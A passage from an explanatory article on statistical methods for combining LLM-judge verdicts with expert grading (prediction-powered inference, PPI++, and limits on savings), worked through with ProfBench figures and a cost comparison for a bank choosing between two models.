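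The judge in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, does only slightly better. If experts grade a random sample of one model's criteria, the corrected rate is just as uncertain as the plain average of their verdicts, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. For a judge like this, the formula saves money only when a team reuses the judge's error rates for other models, and that reuse can give badly wrong results.

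Choosing the sample carefully helps a little. The square-root argument for allocating reports applies here too, and the best ratio of failed to satisfied criteria is

(1 − *θ*)√(*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)) : *θ*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁))

With the rates above, the two sides are equal, so half the expert verdicts should be on each kind of criterion. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each to get rough error rates. But nobody knows which kind a criterion is until an expert has graded it. Selecting criteria by the judge's verdict instead would distort the measured error rates unless the analysis adjusts for it.

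### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more efficient method, *prediction-powered inference*, in 2023. It skips the error rates and measures the judge's average mistake directly:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the large set + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate, on the small set)

Suppose the judge passes 60% of all criteria. On a random sample that experts also grade, the judge passes 62% and the experts pass 58%. The judge's pass rate on the sample is four points higher than the experts', so the estimate of the experts' pass rate on all criteria is 60 − 4 = 56%.

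This works even if the judge favours the model, because the four points include that favouritism. But the experts must grade that model's own reports, so each new model needs a new sample. This makes the loss of access described in *EuroExec* a serious problem.

The saving depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. With a very large number of judge verdicts, the variance of the estimate is

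variance of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) ÷ number of expert verdicts

On ProfBench, the official judge disagrees with the experts on about 21% of verdicts, so the variance of the difference between their verdicts is about 0.21. The variance of the experts' verdicts alone is about 0.25, because the reports satisfy about half of the criteria. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of expert verdicts needed for the same precision by only 16%. A judge that disagreed 30% of the time would make the estimate less precise than using the experts' verdicts alone.

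A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight *λ*:

estimate = experts' pass rate + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the small set)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. For most judges, the best weight is between the two. In the example where the true rate is 57%, it would be about 0.71 for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, which would make the estimate above 58 + 0.71 × (60 − 62) = 56.6%.

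*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the error-rate correction for yes-or-no verdicts. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was also the only method to put the right model, Gemma, clearly ahead, though it overestimated Gemma's lead as 14.9 points instead of 4.8. A poor judge can still cause problems when PPI++ is used.

### The limit on what a judge can save

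Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much any method of this kind could save. They first prove that, with unlimited judge verdicts, the judge can multiply the value of each expert verdict by at most

1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. PPI++ reaches this maximum, so a cleverer formula would not help.

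They then prove that *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Here, that means the judge agrees with the experts on at least 50% of verdicts, but not on a larger share than the model's true pass rate. The multiplier is then at most 2, so using the judge can save at most half of the expert verdicts, even if the judge's own verdicts are free.

For example, suppose a strong model satisfies 90% of the criteria and the judge agrees with the experts on 90% of verdicts. In a very favourable case, the judge catches every real failure and all its mistakes are false fails. There are then as many false fails as real failures, so half of the judge's fail verdicts are wrong. The multiplier in this case is 1.8. A judge that passed every criterion would also agree with the experts on 90% of verdicts, but it wouldn't reduce the number of expert verdicts needed.

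The proof also requires that the verdicts be yes or no, that the experts grade a random sample, and that the estimate be unbiased without further assumptions about the judge. Reusing error rates from other models avoids the limit only by adding such an assumption.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests, the multiplier stayed below 2 almost everywhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the only exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but did not raise the multiplier above the limit for the strongest models. Dorner and colleagues also report that earlier uses of prediction-powered inference to evaluate models rarely increased the effective number of expert verdicts by more than 50%, and never doubled it.

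### Whether expert criteria change the limit

The limit is meant for tasks in which judging is about as hard as answering. An expert's rubric makes judging easier than answering, and Dorner and colleagues say larger savings are possible in such cases. If the judge makes only a fraction *ε* of the mistakes that the model makes, the multiplier can be at most 2/*ε*.

The limit does not currently apply to ProfBench. Its judge agrees with the experts on about 79% of verdicts, while the graded reports satisfied only about half of the criteria, so the judge's error rate is about 0.42 times the generators'. The multiplier could in principle be as high as 4.8, but the actual agreement between judge and experts gives a much lower figure. The next table uses published error rates where they exist and, for ProfBench, assumes that false passes and false fails are equally likely.

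| Case | Criteria satisfied | Judge's agreement | Multiplier | Expert verdicts saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench, reports graded in 2025 | 50% | 79% | 1.5 | 34% |
| ProfBench, a future generator | 90% | 79% | 1.2 | 15% |
| MKA, Google DeepMind's benchmark of professional tasks | about 70% | 96% | about 6 | over 80% |

MKA's criteria state exact values and tolerances, and its judge could make most expert verdicts unnecessary. ProfBench's judge would replace far fewer, although experts wrote both sets of criteria. A rubric alone is therefore not enough, and a team that first spends expert hours clarifying the criteria may need far fewer hours later to check verdicts.

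The saving also shrinks as generators improve, so the judge would be least useful for the strongest models, which developers most want to compare. If a model satisfied 90% of ProfBench's criteria and the judge was still right 79% of the time, the judge would err on about twice as many criteria as the model failed. The limit of 2 would apply again, and the actual multiplier would be only about 1.2.

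### A budget for comparing two models

A bank is choosing between two models to write its memos. Model A is unrelated to the judge and satisfies 57.1% of the criteria. Model B is from the same model family as the judge and satisfies 50%. With the error rates used earlier, the judge passes 60% of the criteria for both.

Each model writes four reports on each of 40 tasks. At o3's prices, the reports cost $24 for both models. The judge's 4,648 verdicts per model cost another $2 in total. Each expert verdict costs $5. The standard errors are for the difference between the two models, in percentage points, and are calculated as if the verdicts were independent.

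| Method | Expert verdicts | Total cost | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0 | $26 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| Experts only | 1,000 | $5,024 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Judge and experts | 600 | $3,026 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Judge and experts | 1,000 | $5,026 | 2.5 | 0 |

The mixed options use PPI++ and split the expert verdicts equally between the two models. With 600 expert verdicts, the mixture is as precise as 1,000 expert verdicts alone and costs $2,000 less. Spending the full $5,000 on the mixture gives a standard error about a fifth lower than spending it on experts alone.

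Using the judge alone costs almost nothing, but it scores models as tied when they are seven points apart. The small standard error makes this result look more reliable than it is, and more verdicts from the judge would not remove the bias. Dorner and colleagues show that even a judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time can be wrong by ten points in either direction on a model's overall score.

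The expert options are less precise than the table suggests, because verdicts on the same report are not independent. If their correlation is 0.05 and the experts grade whole reports with 29 criteria each, the standard error of the experts-only option rises from 3.1 points to 4.9, and the experts could easily miss the difference between A and B. If they instead graded ten criteria on each of about three times as many reports, the standard error would be 3.8, but they would have more to read, so each verdict would cost more than $5.

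Small differences are expensive to detect whichever method the bank uses. To detect a three-point gap, it would want a standard error of about 1.5. Under the table's assumptions, that would cost about $22,000 with experts only and $16,000 with the mixture. If finding the better of two such close models is worth less than that, the bank would save money by treating them as tied and choosing the cheaper one.

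The judge alone is a better choice for comparing two versions of the same model during development. Its error rates will probably be similar for both versions, so most of the bias cancels out. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, a real improvement of ten points would appear as seven, which is enough for a developer to see whether a change helped. The developer can save the expert verdicts for comparing the finished model with a competitor's.

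When the bank does pay experts, it should randomly select most of the criteria they grade. If experts grade only the criteria on which several judges disagree, the bank cannot use their verdicts directly in PPI++. The judge is wrong more often on those criteria than on the rest, so the formula would apply the wrong correction to the whole score.
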